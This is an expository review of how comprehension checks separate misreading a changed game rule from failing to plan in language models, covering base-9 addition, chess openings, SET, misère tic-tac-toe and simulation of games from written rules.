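# Comprehension checks for changed game rules: telling misunderstanding from failure to plan in language models

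## What a comprehension check is meant to separate

A comprehension check is a short question that tests whether a language model has understood an unusual instruction. Language models learn from very large collections of text, which describe chess, tic-tac-toe and many other games as people ordinarily play them. To find out whether a model reasons about a game or repeats what it learned from that text, researchers change one of the rules and have the model play again. The ordinary rule is called the *default rule*, and its replacement is the *changed rule* (some papers write "counterfactual"). Models tend to play worse under the changed rule, but it is hard to explain why.

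A model that plays badly after a rule change may have missed the change and kept playing the old game. Or it may have understood the change but failed at *planning*, which means choosing a move by what it leads to several moves later. Clearer wording may fix a misreading, but it won't help a model that cannot plan. A comprehension check helps tell these two problems apart. It is easier than the game itself, and its right answer differs between the default rule and the changed one, so a model still following the default rule gets it wrong. Wu, Qiu and colleagues named the check and first defined it formally in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023).

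### Why a worse score is ambiguous

Besides misreading and poor planning, unfamiliar positions can cause errors on their own, and a changed rule leads the game into positions that ordinary play seldom produces. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) kept the rules of chess the same and varied only the familiarity of the positions. Illegal moves became sharply more frequent as the positions became less familiar. GPT-5, with a moderate allowance for reasoning, still proposed an illegal move in more than 10% of the unfamiliar positions, although it wrote about five times as much reasoning there as in familiar ones.

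Unfamiliar wording can have a similar effect. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) presented tic-tac-toe as a number game. Two players take turns claiming numbers, and the first to hold three that add up to a set total wins. When the numbers are arranged in a suitable square, the winning triples are the rows, columns and diagonals of the ordinary board. In a version with the numbers 6 to 14 and a total of 30, four of the six models played as well as before or better. For the other two, the share of optimal moves fell, from 88% to 79% for GPT-5 nano and from 90% to 78% for GPT-OSS. A ten-point drop after a rule change might therefore reflect only an unfamiliar description for those two models.

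A model that already makes mistakes under the default rule will also make them under the changed one, so only the difference between its two scores is evidence about the effect of the rule change. Rada and Lisý found that in ordinary tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, most small and mid-sized models made between four and twelve mistakes per hundred moves, while the largest ones they tested played almost perfectly.

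### From reading a rule to winning

Between the stated rule and a won game, a model has to do at least six things:

1. read the rule;
2. hold it against habit, that is, keep to it when the default rule suggests something else;
3. apply it to one move;
4. track the position, keeping a correct record of the board as moves are made (*state tracking*);
5. look ahead to the replies and what follows them;
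6. choose the move that serves the goal of the game.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of 84 groups of chess studies, makes a finer division into nine stages, including look-ahead, longer-range planning, move selection, explanation and assessment of one's own confidence. The first stage combines knowledge of the rules with knowledge of the board. A rule-change experiment needs to separate them, because a model can know the rule and still lose track of the pieces.

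An experiment by Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, suggests that holding a rule against habit should be listed separately from reading it. Alam gave fourteen image-reading models finished boards from four games and asked who had won or lost. Half the questions stated the usual rule and half its reverse, so that in tic-tac-toe a player with three in a row lost. A finished board requires no tracking or planning, yet average accuracy fell from 67.1% under the usual rules to 52.5% under the reversed ones. Guessing would give 50%. The best model, GPT-5.2, fell from 93.7% to 86.0% on the tic-tac-toe boards.

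Alam then replaced the words "winner" and "loser" with invented tags, KAP and POM, but kept the same boards and reversed rule. Accuracy under the reversed rule rose to 63.1%, compared with 65.4% under the usual rule. When the prompt added that KAP meant a favorable outcome and POM an unfavorable one, most of the gap returned, with accuracy at 66.2% under the usual rule and 53.5% under the reversed one. I think this is fairly good evidence that the models could follow the reversed rule and that the familiar meaning of winning interfered.

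People can also hear a rule and fail to act on it. In *Stuck in the moment*, Garcia and Dick (2013) had preschool children sort cards by one feature, such as color, and later told them to sort the same cards by another, such as shape. About 70% kept sorting by the old feature, even when a month had passed before the switch. Several language models made a comparable mistake on a puzzle in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026). The puzzle resembled the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant does better to switch doors. Its details made staying the right answer, but the models recommended switching.

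State-tracking errors, by contrast, become more common as the game goes on. In the game transcripts behind *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026), about one move in ten was invalid. Early moves were mostly legal, and invalid ones became markedly more common from the middle of the game. Some decline is expected even if the model is equally accurate on every update. A model that updates the board correctly 99% of the time has a 74% chance of still having it right after thirty updates, if errors are independent and never corrected. This is called *compounding error*, and it is easy to mistake for bad planning when looking only at the final score.

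The last item on the list, *goal pursuit*, is choosing moves because they serve the goal. It differs from planning because a model might be able to find the winning move and still not play to win.

### Restating the rule and applying it once

Comprehension checks come in two main forms. A *restatement check* asks the model to state the changed rule or what follows from it, for example, "What happens to a player who completes three in a row?" A *one-step check* asks it to apply the rule to a single move or case, such as "X completes a row with this move. Who wins?" The two forms differ in how many of the listed abilities they test.

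| Ability | Restatement check | One-step check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | Yes | Yes |
| Holding it against habit | Hardly | In one case |
| Applying it to one move | No | Yes |
| Tracking the position | No | Only the board shown |
| Looking ahead | No | No |
| Choosing the move that serves the goal | No | No |

The entry "hardly" matters most in practice. A model can answer a restatement check by repeating a sentence from its prompt, and the default rule may only influence it once it has to make a decision. Psychologists call the human version goal neglect. *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* describes people who can state a rule but make no attempt to follow it.

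*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports a similar case. In one game, the written rules made a player who acquired one kind of good lose any other kind they held, apparently through an oversight. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the omission when asked whether the rules contained mistakes. But when models had to work out the next state of the game from the same rules, they let the player keep the goods, as common sense would suggest.

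A model can also pass a restatement check and still fail for reasons that have little to do with habit or planning. In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents office-style computer tasks and simulated robot tasks, each under an arbitrary rule. Before the agent's first action, they asked it a multiple-choice question about the rule in a separate copy of the conversation, so that answering could not help it act. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, learning the rules from video, answered 97% of the computer questions and 98% of the robot questions correctly, but completed 58% of the computer runs and 20% of the robot runs.

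Misunderstanding cannot explain a gap that wide, and a failure to plan may not explain it either. In one robot run, the agent knew the order in which to load four blocks but failed to seat the first one in its cell and gave up. To guard separately against habit, Liu and colleagues wrote three conflicting rules for every task, so that an agent with one fixed way of acting could satisfy at most one of them. On the computer tasks where they tried all three rules, GPT-6 Astra succeeded under all three only 38% of the time.

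### One position in full

Misère tic-tac-toe, an existing variant in which completing three in a row loses, is small enough to show what each kind of question can detect. With best play it ends in a draw, according to Plus' *Tic-tac-toe, the other way around!* (2014), and the first player should begin in the center. A first player who begins on an edge or in a corner loses to a competent opponent, as *Move first, and become unbeatable* (2022) explains.

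On a tic-tac-toe board with squares numbered 1 to 9 by rows, X holds 1, 2 and 4, O holds 5, 7 and 8, and it is X's turn.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1: X | 2: X | 3 |
| 4: X | 5: O | 6 |
| 7: O | 8: O | 9 |

Taking square 3 completes the top row for X, which immediately wins the game under the default rule and loses it under the changed rule. This is a *conflict position*, where the best move under the default rule is a bad move under the changed rule.

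Taking square 9 doesn't complete a line for X. O must choose between 3 and 6. Taking 3 would complete O's diagonal 3-5-7 and lose, so O takes 6, which is safe. X then has to take square 3, the only one left, and loses.

Square 6 doesn't complete a line either, but it forces a win because O can then take only square 3 or square 9. O loses either way, since square 3 completes the diagonal 3-5-7 and square 9 completes the bottom row.

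Suppose a researcher asks, "Which move completes a row for X?" The answer is 3. A model that knows this, and knows that completing a row loses, can rule out 3. To tell whether 6 or 9 is better, it has to look ahead to O's reply.

Another weakness of the question is that its answer is 3 under both rules, so a model that never noticed the change would pass. "If X takes 3, who wins?" is a proper one-step check because the answer is X under the default rule and O under the changed one. Alam's control shows how much the wording matters. When the prompts asked about the board itself, such as who had formed the winning pattern, average accuracy was nearly the same under both rules (71.0% and 68.8%). The large gap appeared only when the models had to say who won or lost.

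If X plays square 3, that suggests habit, but the move alone doesn't show whether the model never understood the changed rule or understood it and reverted to the old one. Square 9 suggests that the model understands the changed rule but doesn't look ahead, and square 6 suggests that it does both.

A model could also choose these squares for other reasons. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, a player would choose square 9 to block O's bottom row. A model might avoid completing its own row, as the changed rule requires, but then block O out of habit, which helps O under this rule. Square 6 is the worst of the three moves in ordinary tic-tac-toe because it neither wins nor blocks anything. A model that simply reversed its usual preferences would therefore find the winning move without looking ahead.

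### Why one position proves little

A player that picks randomly among the three squares takes each one a third of the time. Comparing this player with some idealized ones shows how little evidence a single move provides.

| How the player chooses | Square 3 | Square 9 | Square 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the default rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids its own rows, otherwise guesses | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
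| Avoids its own rows, blocks O's | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Applies the changed rule and looks ahead | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reverses its usual preferences | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A model that looks ahead is three times as likely to play 6 as one that picks at random, but only twice as likely as one that avoids its own rows and otherwise guesses. Testing more positions quickly strengthens the evidence. Over five different positions with the same structure, a random player finds every winning move once in 243 attempts, and a player that avoids its own rows and guesses does so once in 32. Avoiding the immediately losing square is much weaker evidence, because a random player does that five times running in about 13% of attempts. Detecting a player with reversed preferences requires positions in which the winning move is not also the worst one under the default rule, because such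 a player would pass any number of positions like these.

The *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes before it gives its move, is not a safe substitute for this counting. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a small model that chose the center, the one best move in an ordinary tic-tac-toe position, but justified it by pointing to a diagonal on which no win was available. The same model wrote that another board was full when it still had empty squares.

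The results of whole games also need careful interpretation, because they depend on the opponent. In Connect Four, the three strongest models that Rada and Lisý tested won all ten of their games against a random player but lost all ten against a program that chooses moves by simulating many continuations. A model that makes only legal moves can also do worse than random play. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) restricted small language models to the legal moves of a newly invented strategy game, and they did worse than a player choosing among those moves at random.

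## The 2023 checks in arithmetic, SET and chess

Wu and colleagues devised the comprehension check in 2023 to rule out misunderstanding as the reason scores fell when they changed the usual conditions of a task. They changed one condition in each of eleven tasks, such as the number base in arithmetic or the starting squares in chess. GPT-4, the strongest of the four models they tested, scored lower after the change in all eleven. Besides arithmetic, chess and the card game SET, the tasks were running code, writing code, finding the subject and verb of a sentence, logical deduction, placing objects in a room, drawing, fingering chords and recalling notes from a melody.

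The 2023 scores are now out of date. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reported that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in a small test of number bases, whatever the base. The gap between knowing a rule and using it has lasted longer, and Liu and colleagues still found it in the ICLWorld agents in 2026.

### How the check works

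Wu and colleagues treat a task as a function *f* that turns an input into an answer under a "world" *w*, the set of conditions that apply. If the task is addition, the input might be 27 + 62, and the world is the number base. The answer is 89 in base 10. In base 9, which has no digit 9, it is 100, because 7 + 2 gives 0 and carries 1, and so does 2 + 6 plus the carried 1.

One part of the prompt describes the task, *f*, and another describes the world. If *f* is about equally hard in the default and changed worlds, a lower score in the changed world suggests that the model's method suits only the default one, but a model that missed the change would also score lower.

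The comprehension check is a control task, *g*, with its own input *x*′. It has to be much simpler than *f*, and its right answer must tell the two worlds apart:

*g*(*x*′, changed world) ≠ *g*(*x*′, default world)

The researchers also use the same description of the world for *f* and *g*. For base 9, the model's task in *g* is to give the next number. The number after 28 is 30 in base 9 and 29 in base 10.

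Using the same description matters because the result of the check depends on the wording as well as the model. For the drawing task, Wu and colleagues tried two prompts and kept whichever gave each model the better check score. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored more than 20 points lower on the check with the other prompt, and Claude scored almost zero with the prompt that suited GPT-4. A failed check therefore shows that one description didn't work for one model, though another description might.

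The definition doesn't include a way to measure "simpler". Wu and colleagues say they relied on intuition, which leaves room for two kinds of mistake. The check may leave out the step where a model goes wrong in the main task, or it may be hard enough that a model fails it because of difficulties specific to the check.

Their programming task illustrates the second problem. They invented a language, ThonPy, that matches Python except that it counts positions in a list or word from 1 instead of 0. One check item asks for item 4 of "qrstu", which is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. GPT-3.5 answered 94.1% of these items correctly for Python but only 25.9% for ThonPy. It could clearly evaluate the expressions, so the rule change caused the failure. But a one-step check like this can't show whether GPT-3.5 misread the new rule or reverted to Python's. Wu and colleagues saw no easy way to check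 understanding of ThonPy without also testing the skill of running code.

### Base-9 addition

All the GPT-4 scores from here on come from prompts that asked it to reason step by step, unless stated otherwise.

Wu and colleagues gave each model 1,000 two-digit sums per base, chosen so that the answer in the changed base always differed from the answer in base 10. GPT-4 got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It scored 90% on the comprehension check.

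Of the 200 check items, half were numbers ending in the highest digit of the base and half ended in 0. The items ending in 0 detect a model that carries every time, but they break the requirement that the two answers differ, because 21 comes after 20 in both base 9 and base 10. A model that ignored the base entirely would therefore score 50%. Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2, a Google model, scored 53.5%, so these scores are no evidence that either understood base 9.

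GPT-4 made 20 errors on the check, so it was right on at least 80% of the 100 items that require a carry. A two-digit sum carries at most twice, and two steps at 80% accuracy would leave 64% of the sums correct, well above the observed 38.6%. At that rate, carrying errors can't explain the result. Unlike counting up by one, addition also requires summing single digits in the new base. In base 9, for example, 7 + 6 is 14. The check doesn't test this, so GPT-4 may have understood base 9 and still got these sums wrong.

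### Chess openings

For chess, Wu and colleagues swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and asked whether an opening of two moves by each side was legal. One of their examples for the ordinary board is 1. e4 e6 2. Be2 Bc5, in which each side advances the pawn in front of its king and then brings out a bishop. With the pieces swapped, White's bishops start on b1 and g1. Pawns still block both bishops after the first move, so neither can reach e2 and the opening is illegal.

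GPT-4 judged 87.8% of the openings correctly on the ordinary board and 53.6% on the changed one. Guessing would get 50% right, and with 400 openings the 3.6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The check asked only where the knights and bishops start, which makes it a restatement check. All 120 of GPT-4's answers were correct, but they were fifteen repetitions for each of eight pieces, with settings that make repeated answers similar. The result is better read as showing that GPT-4 reliably knew eight facts. It does show that GPT-4 could work out the new starting position from the prompt. The check did not test whether GPT-4 could follow the pawns, remember how each piece moves and see whether anything is in the way, which judging an opening also requires.

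A score near 50% also shows that GPT-4 was not simply judging the changed openings by the ordinary board. Each opening was legal on exactly one of the two boards, so a model that did this with GPT-4's accuracy on the ordinary board would score about 12%.

Several other explanations remain for GPT-4's 53.6%. The model may have guessed, or given nearly the same answer every time. It may also have used the ordinary board for about 45% of the openings and the new board for the rest, with its usual accuracy on both. Openings with the same answer on both boards would help distinguish guessing from mixing up the boards, because a model that mixed them up would do well on these openings, while one that guessed would still score 50%.

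### SET

In SET, each card has a color, a shape, a shading and a number, each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every attribute, they are all the same or all different. Wu and colleagues changed only the rule for number, so that two cards had to share a number and the third had to differ. They showed the model twelve cards, named two that belonged to the only set on the board and asked for the third. GPT-4 found it every time under the ordinary rule and 61% of the time under the changed one.

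In the SET check, the model must apply the rule to decide whether three given cards form a set. For example, three striped cards showing one blue oval, two red squiggles and three green diamonds form a set under the ordinary rule. They don't form one under the changed rule, because their numbers are all different. GPT-4 scored 96% on this check.

Some of these items also can't show which rule a model is using. The invalid examples were three cards drawn at random, which rarely form a set under either rule, so "no" is usually the right answer whichever rule the model applies. If valid and invalid examples were equally common, a model that ignored the change would score about 50%.

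| | Base-9 addition | Chess openings | SET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of check | One-step | Restatement | One-step |
| GPT-4 on the check | 90% | 100% | 96% |
| Check score if the model ignores the change | 50% | 0% | About 50% |
| GPT-4 on the task, default rule | 98.2% | 87.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4 on the task, changed rule | 38.6% | 53.6% | 61% |
| Changed-rule score from guessing | Near 0% | 50% | 10% |
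| Changed-rule score if the model ignores the change | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The SET check is more informative than the chess check, although chess has the highest check score. In chess, a model can name the starting squares without ever using them to judge a move. In SET, a model that can tell whether any three cards form a set knows enough to solve the main task, since it could try each of the ten remaining cards in turn.

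Even at 96% accuracy, errors in applying the rule could add up over ten cards and account for much of the drop. A model that tested all ten cards with that accuracy would get every verdict right only 66% of the time, if its errors were independent. If it stopped at the first card it accepted, it would find the right one about 80% of the time. GPT-4 may not have worked this way, but 66% is close to its actual 61%.

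The changed game is also slightly harder. Under the ordinary rule, two cards determine the third, so a model can work out the missing card without looking at the board. Under the changed rule, either of two cards would complete the set, so the model has to look for both on the board. If the given cards both show two symbols, for example, the third may show one or three.

### When the search gets harder

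Wu and colleagues also made SET harder without changing the rules, by naming only one card of the set or none. Naming two cards leaves ten possible answers, naming one leaves 55 pairs, and naming none leaves 220 triples.

| Cards to find | Possible answers | GPT-4, default rule | GPT-4, changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 100% | 61% |
| Two | 55 | 24% | 6% |
| Three | 220 | 15% | 3% |

In the hardest version, GPT-4 found only 15% of the sets under the ordinary rule and 3% under the changed rule, even though it made no mistakes on the check for the ordinary rule and scored 96% on the check for the changed one. Most of the failure comes from the search itself, since GPT-4 missed most of the sets even under the ordinary rule. Without that result, the scores for the changed rule could be taken as evidence that GPT-4 knew the new rule and fell back on the old one.

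The rule change still seems to matter, and perhaps more when GPT-4 has to find more cards. Its score under the changed rule was 61% of its ordinary score when it had to find one card, a quarter when it had to find two and a fifth when it had to find three. With 100 boards per condition, the last two ratios are based on only a few successes.

Longer sums show a similar pattern. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues interpret the smaller drop in base 10 as a sign of memorization, because a model that remembers answers benefits less when problems are short.

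### Passing and failing in the same answer

In two of the other tasks, the model answered the check and the main task together. These tasks come closest to showing a model state a rule and break it at the same time.

One task described a room with three objects, such as a fridge on the west side, and asked for their coordinates. The prompt defined each compass direction as a pair of numbers, and the check asked the model to write those definitions into its answer. When Wu and colleagues rotated the directions by 180 degrees, GPT-4 copied the definitions correctly every time but placed all three objects correctly in only 9% of the rooms, compared with 98% under the usual directions. Random placement would succeed about 17% of the time. Unlike the chess score, this below-chance score suggests habit, because a model that kept using the usual directions would consistently put objects on the wrong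 sides.

The other task asked for code that draws an object with a line above it, and then for code that draws the same picture upside down. GPT-4 moved the line correctly in 99% of cases, so it understood the instruction well enough to apply it to a line, but it often left objects such as houses and penguins upright. Human judges accepted 93.1% of its ordinary drawings of objects that have a normal way up, but only 44.0% of the flipped ones. For objects with no normal way up, acceptance fell less, from 76.2% to 58.0%.

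### Did the models have enough room to work?

People might also do badly at base-9 addition if they had to answer quickly. Wu and colleagues address this objection using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, which is what someone can do in principle, and *performance*, which is what they do under actual conditions. They suppose that people have the competence to adapt to new rules but may need time to reason and revise. They concede that their tests may not have given the models a comparable chance.

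Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step had uneven effects. Its score rose from 21% to 61% on changed SET and from 23.4% to 38.6% on base-9 addition, but only from 50.0% to 53.6% on changed chess. On base-8 addition, its score fell from 82.3% to 60.2%.

Worked examples helped much more. Wu and colleagues put up to sixteen solved sums in the prompt, each written out column by column with the carrying explained.

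| Worked examples | Base 9 | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.6% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 48.1% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 67.0% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 85.8% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 88.4% | 99.9% |

In the version of their paper published in 2024, Wu and colleagues stress that a substantial gap remains and that the gains were leveling off, so more examples alone are unlikely to close it. That is fair, but the examples removed about four-fifths of the gap and brought base-9 addition almost level with GPT-4's 90% score on the check. Demonstrations could therefore fix most of the original failure.

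It is less clear which problem the examples fixed, because they lengthen the model's working but also show it a procedure. The checks already included some procedural guidance. The arithmetic check included an instruction to count through the preceding numbers and continue the sequence, and the SET check included one to verify the attributes one by one. The main tasks included only a general instruction to think step by step, so better instructions in the checks may explain part of the performance gap between the checks and the tasks.

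Another way to test competence is to give a model repeated attempts, which adds no instruction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight reasoning models 32 tries at each of many addition and multiplication problems in base 7 and base 10. One small model solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on its first try but 98% at least once within 32 tries. The same model never solved a base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits. Its first-try scores look like failure on both tasks, but it seems to lack the ability only for the multiplication. Counting one correct answer in 32 as success is still a generous standard, since the model may be unable to tell which answer is correct.

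### Limits that Wu and colleagues acknowledge

Wu and colleagues tried to make each changed task as hard as the original, but they doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10, and base 11 has an extra digit to learn. In the melody task, a musician might recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. A lower score could reflect that extra step, although needing it may itself be a sign of dependence on the familiar key.

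Other problems make the models look better than they are. Familiarity with a changed rule clearly helps. GPT-4 scored higher in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in base 9, which is closer to base 10 but rare. Nobody outside the companies that train the models knows how often a changed rule appears in the training text. A model may also translate a problem back into one it remembers, for example by undoing the replacement when a logic puzzle uses "headphones" in place of "dogs" throughout.

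Unless a model passes the check perfectly, the check cannot fully separate misunderstanding the rule from failing to use it. Wu and colleagues argue that the gaps are often large enough to indicate dependence on the default rule anyway. This argument is reasonable for GPT-4, which usually scored high on the checks, but weaker for the other models. PaLM-2 named the starting squares in changed chess correctly only 23.3% of the time, and its judgments of openings were no better than guessing even on the ordinary board, so its chess results provide almost no evidence about the effect of the rule change.

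### Using a rule without playing a game

None of the eleven tasks involves playing a game over many moves. The chess task comes closest, because the model has to keep track of the position for four moves. But the model is given those moves, which need not be good ones, and never has to pick a move, anticipate a reply or try to win. SET requires a search through the cards, but the cards stay where they are and no opponent responds. In the addition task, each step follows from the last, so the model has no choices to make.

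These experiments can therefore show that a model understands a changed rule and still fails to use it, but not that the failure lies in planning. GPT-4 could have judged every opening on the changed board correctly and still played badly from those positions because it didn't look ahead. A test of planning has to make the model choose moves whose value depends on what the opponent does next. Later work does this with Atomic chess, a variant in which captures cause explosions, and where a model may refute a move and then play it.

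## Simulating games from written rules, one move and several moves ahead

Following a game move by move is harder than judging a short opening and easier than playing to win. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the complete written rules of 35 games and asked for the position after one move and after several. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All four are now well behind the best models, but how their scores fall over several moves is still informative.

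### How the rules are written

Researchers in general game playing build programs that can play any game from its rules alone. They write those rules in the *Game Description Language*, in which a position is a list of facts. The fact "(location pacman 5 3)", for example, puts Pac-Man at coordinates 5, 3. Rules derive new facts from old ones:

```
(<= (next (cell ?u ?v b))
    (does ?player (move ?p ?u ?v ?x ?y)))
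```

The arrow means "if", and a name that begins with a question mark can stand for anything. If a player moves piece *p* from square (*u*, *v*) to square (*x*, *y*), then square (*u*, *v*) is blank in the next position.

*Procedural Content Generation for GDL Descriptions of Simplified Boardgames* (2015) explains that GDL has no built-in arithmetic or game board, so every description has to define its own. GDL also doesn't assume that things stay as they are until something changes them. After each move, the simulator keeps only the facts that some "next" rule produces, so a piece that didn't move disappears unless one of those rules carries it over.

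Świechowski and colleagues chose their 35 games from 86 public descriptions, taking those with the most facts, those that changed most from move to move, those on which models did best and worst in a trial run, and those that best separated the models. The averages therefore cover a deliberately uneven collection, which includes chess, Othello, a Rubik's Cube and five versions of checkers.

### One move and five

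The models had four tasks:

- **Next position:** work out the new position from the current one and the players' moves.
- **Legal moves:** list every legal move in a position.
- **Given moves:** start from the beginning of the game, apply a supplied sequence of moves and write the final position.
- **Own moves:** choose a legal sequence from the beginning of the game and write the final position.

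One score, the Jaccard index, measures overlap by dividing the number of facts the answer shares with the correct position by the number that appear in either. The strict score counts only exact answers. If the correct position has ten facts and a model gets nine right and one wrong, the overlap is 9/11, or 82%, but the strict score is zero. The table gives average strict scores.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
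|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next position | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| Legal moves | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| Five given moves | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Five own moves | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

Listing all legal moves is harder than applying one, partly because a single omission makes the list wrong. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the exact next position 85% of the time but listed every legal move correctly only 15% of the time. During a game, a model can't choose a legal move it has missed, and this may look like bad planning. A later experiment with a sliding puzzle avoids this problem by supplying the legal moves.

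The next-position task works much like a one-step check, but the right answer is usually the same under the written rules and the familiar ones. So a model that identifies chess from the word "rook" could answer from what it has already learned about rooks.

### What compounding errors predict

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of getting *t* steps right in a row is *p* to the power *t*. This formula assumes that errors are independent and uncorrected, and that every step is equally reliable, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

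Under those assumptions, a model with 95% accuracy per step has a 36% chance of completing twenty steps without an error, and a model with 99% accuracy has an 82% chance. The chance of an error-free run drops below half at the 14th step for the first model and at the 69th for the second. A modest gain on a one-step test can therefore make a model reliable over sequences about five times as long.

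For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.956 to the fifth power is about 0.80, compared with the observed 0.734. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.836 to the fifth power is about 0.41, well below the observed 0.591. One reason for the mismatch is that the games differ in difficulty. Suppose a model scores 100% on one game and 60% on another. Its 80% average predicts 33% after five moves, but raising each game's score to the fifth power before averaging gives 100% and about 8%, for an average of 54%. The next table therefore also includes a prediction calculated this way.

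| Model | One move | Predicted from the average | Predicted game by game | Observed after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 80% | 83% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 41% | 58% | 59.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 80.6% | 34% | 56% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 31.3% | 0.3% | 14% | 13.3% |

The game-by-game predictions for Flash and Llama look almost perfect partly by luck, because the one-move and five-move tasks start from different positions. The prompt for the next-position task includes the current position, whereas in the given-moves task the model has to derive the starting position from the rules. Świechowski and colleagues also ran the given-moves task at other lengths, including a single move, which separates the difficulty of deriving the starting position from that of tracking the moves that follow.

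| Given moves | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.3% | 67.9% | 34.7% | 13.4% |
| 2 | 83.7% | 66.1% | 40.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 63.4% | 37.7% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 70.3% | 50.7% | 35.1% | 0.9% |

GPT-OSS does about as well after ten moves as after one. Its entire drop from 80.6% to 38.9% is present after the first move, so it has little to do with errors compounding over later moves. About two-thirds of Flash's drop and about two-fifths of Gemini 2.5 Pro's are present after one move.

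A better prediction for Gemini 2.5 Pro takes its score after one given move in each game and multiplies it by its next-position accuracy four times. This gives an average of 74%, close to the observed 73.4%. The same calculation gives 42% for Flash, which actually scored 59.1%, so Flash's errors can't be independent. They probably cluster in cases that go wrong early, while the other cases have few errors. A later move may also remove some errors by overwriting a square that the model had recorded wrongly.

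Errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, a task that required no planning. Most models got the first total right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of having made no errors. When the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, later accuracy fell further. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect.

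*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed as a law. According to the survey, long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

Formatting errors also affect scores. In a game called *battlebrushes*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% after one given move, 5% after two, 30% after five and 90% after ten. Compounding errors can't explain the recovery from 5% to 90%. Świechowski and colleagues report that the model repeatedly misused brackets in this game even when it had the facts right, which probably explains much of the variation.

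Performance can drop sharply between one move and several without any failure to plan. In the given-moves task, the models did not have to choose moves, so every error came from deriving the starting position, applying the rules, keeping track of the position or writing it down.

### Silently correcting the rules

Some of these errors came from rules that conflict with common sense. In the trading game *farmers*, the models let players keep goods that they should have lost under the written rules, although Gemini 2.5 Pro could name the missing rules when asked about mistakes.

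In *farmers*, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95% of single moves right from positions given in its prompt. From the start of the game, it scored 95% after one move, 55% after two and 30% after five. If errors were independent and occurred at the one-move rate, it would have scored 77% after five. The missing rules may explain much of the gap between 77% and 30%, because they matter only once a player holds something to lose. But the model's 95% on single moves from the prompt's positions suggests either that it sometimes followed the flawed rules or that the flaw affected few of those positions.

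The question about mistakes is an informal comprehension check and weak evidence by itself. The researchers put it to one model about one game, after they had found the flaw themselves. The question also encourages a model to look for mistakes, whereas the simulation prompt doesn't. During simulation, a model may detect that a rule is missing and fill it in as a reasonable guess at what the writer intended, although the task was to give the exact position.

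Two small versions of checkers provide stronger evidence because the models faced the same rules in two settings. The starting positions list both white and black squares, but the rules carry over only the black ones, so the white squares should disappear after the first move. The models often kept them. Gemini 2.5 Pro got every next position right in both games when the prompt supplied the current position. When it had to work from the start of the game, it got no positions right after one move, and its answers overlapped with the correct positions by only about half.

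This probably happened because the positions in the prompts no longer contained white squares, so the model had nothing to remove. These two games account for nearly six of the nine points between Gemini 2.5 Pro's average on the next-position task and its average after one given move. A single mistaken assumption about how the rules work can thus cause total failure on a task that requires no planning and in which errors cannot compound.

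### Tasks without a goal

None of the four tasks requires a model to win. In the own-moves task, the prompt explicitly allows random moves as long as they are legal. The game descriptions include rules for winning, but a model never needs them to answer.

Four games appear in both an ordinary version and a "suicide" version, in which the ordinary winner loses. After five given moves, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% on both versions of Connect Four and of large tic-tac-toe. It scored 90% on ordinary dots and boxes and 85% on the suicide version, and 75% and 65% on the two versions of Othello. Scores for single games come in steps of five points, which suggests twenty cases per game, so these differences between versions mean little. A model could have scored just as well without noticing that the goal was reversed.

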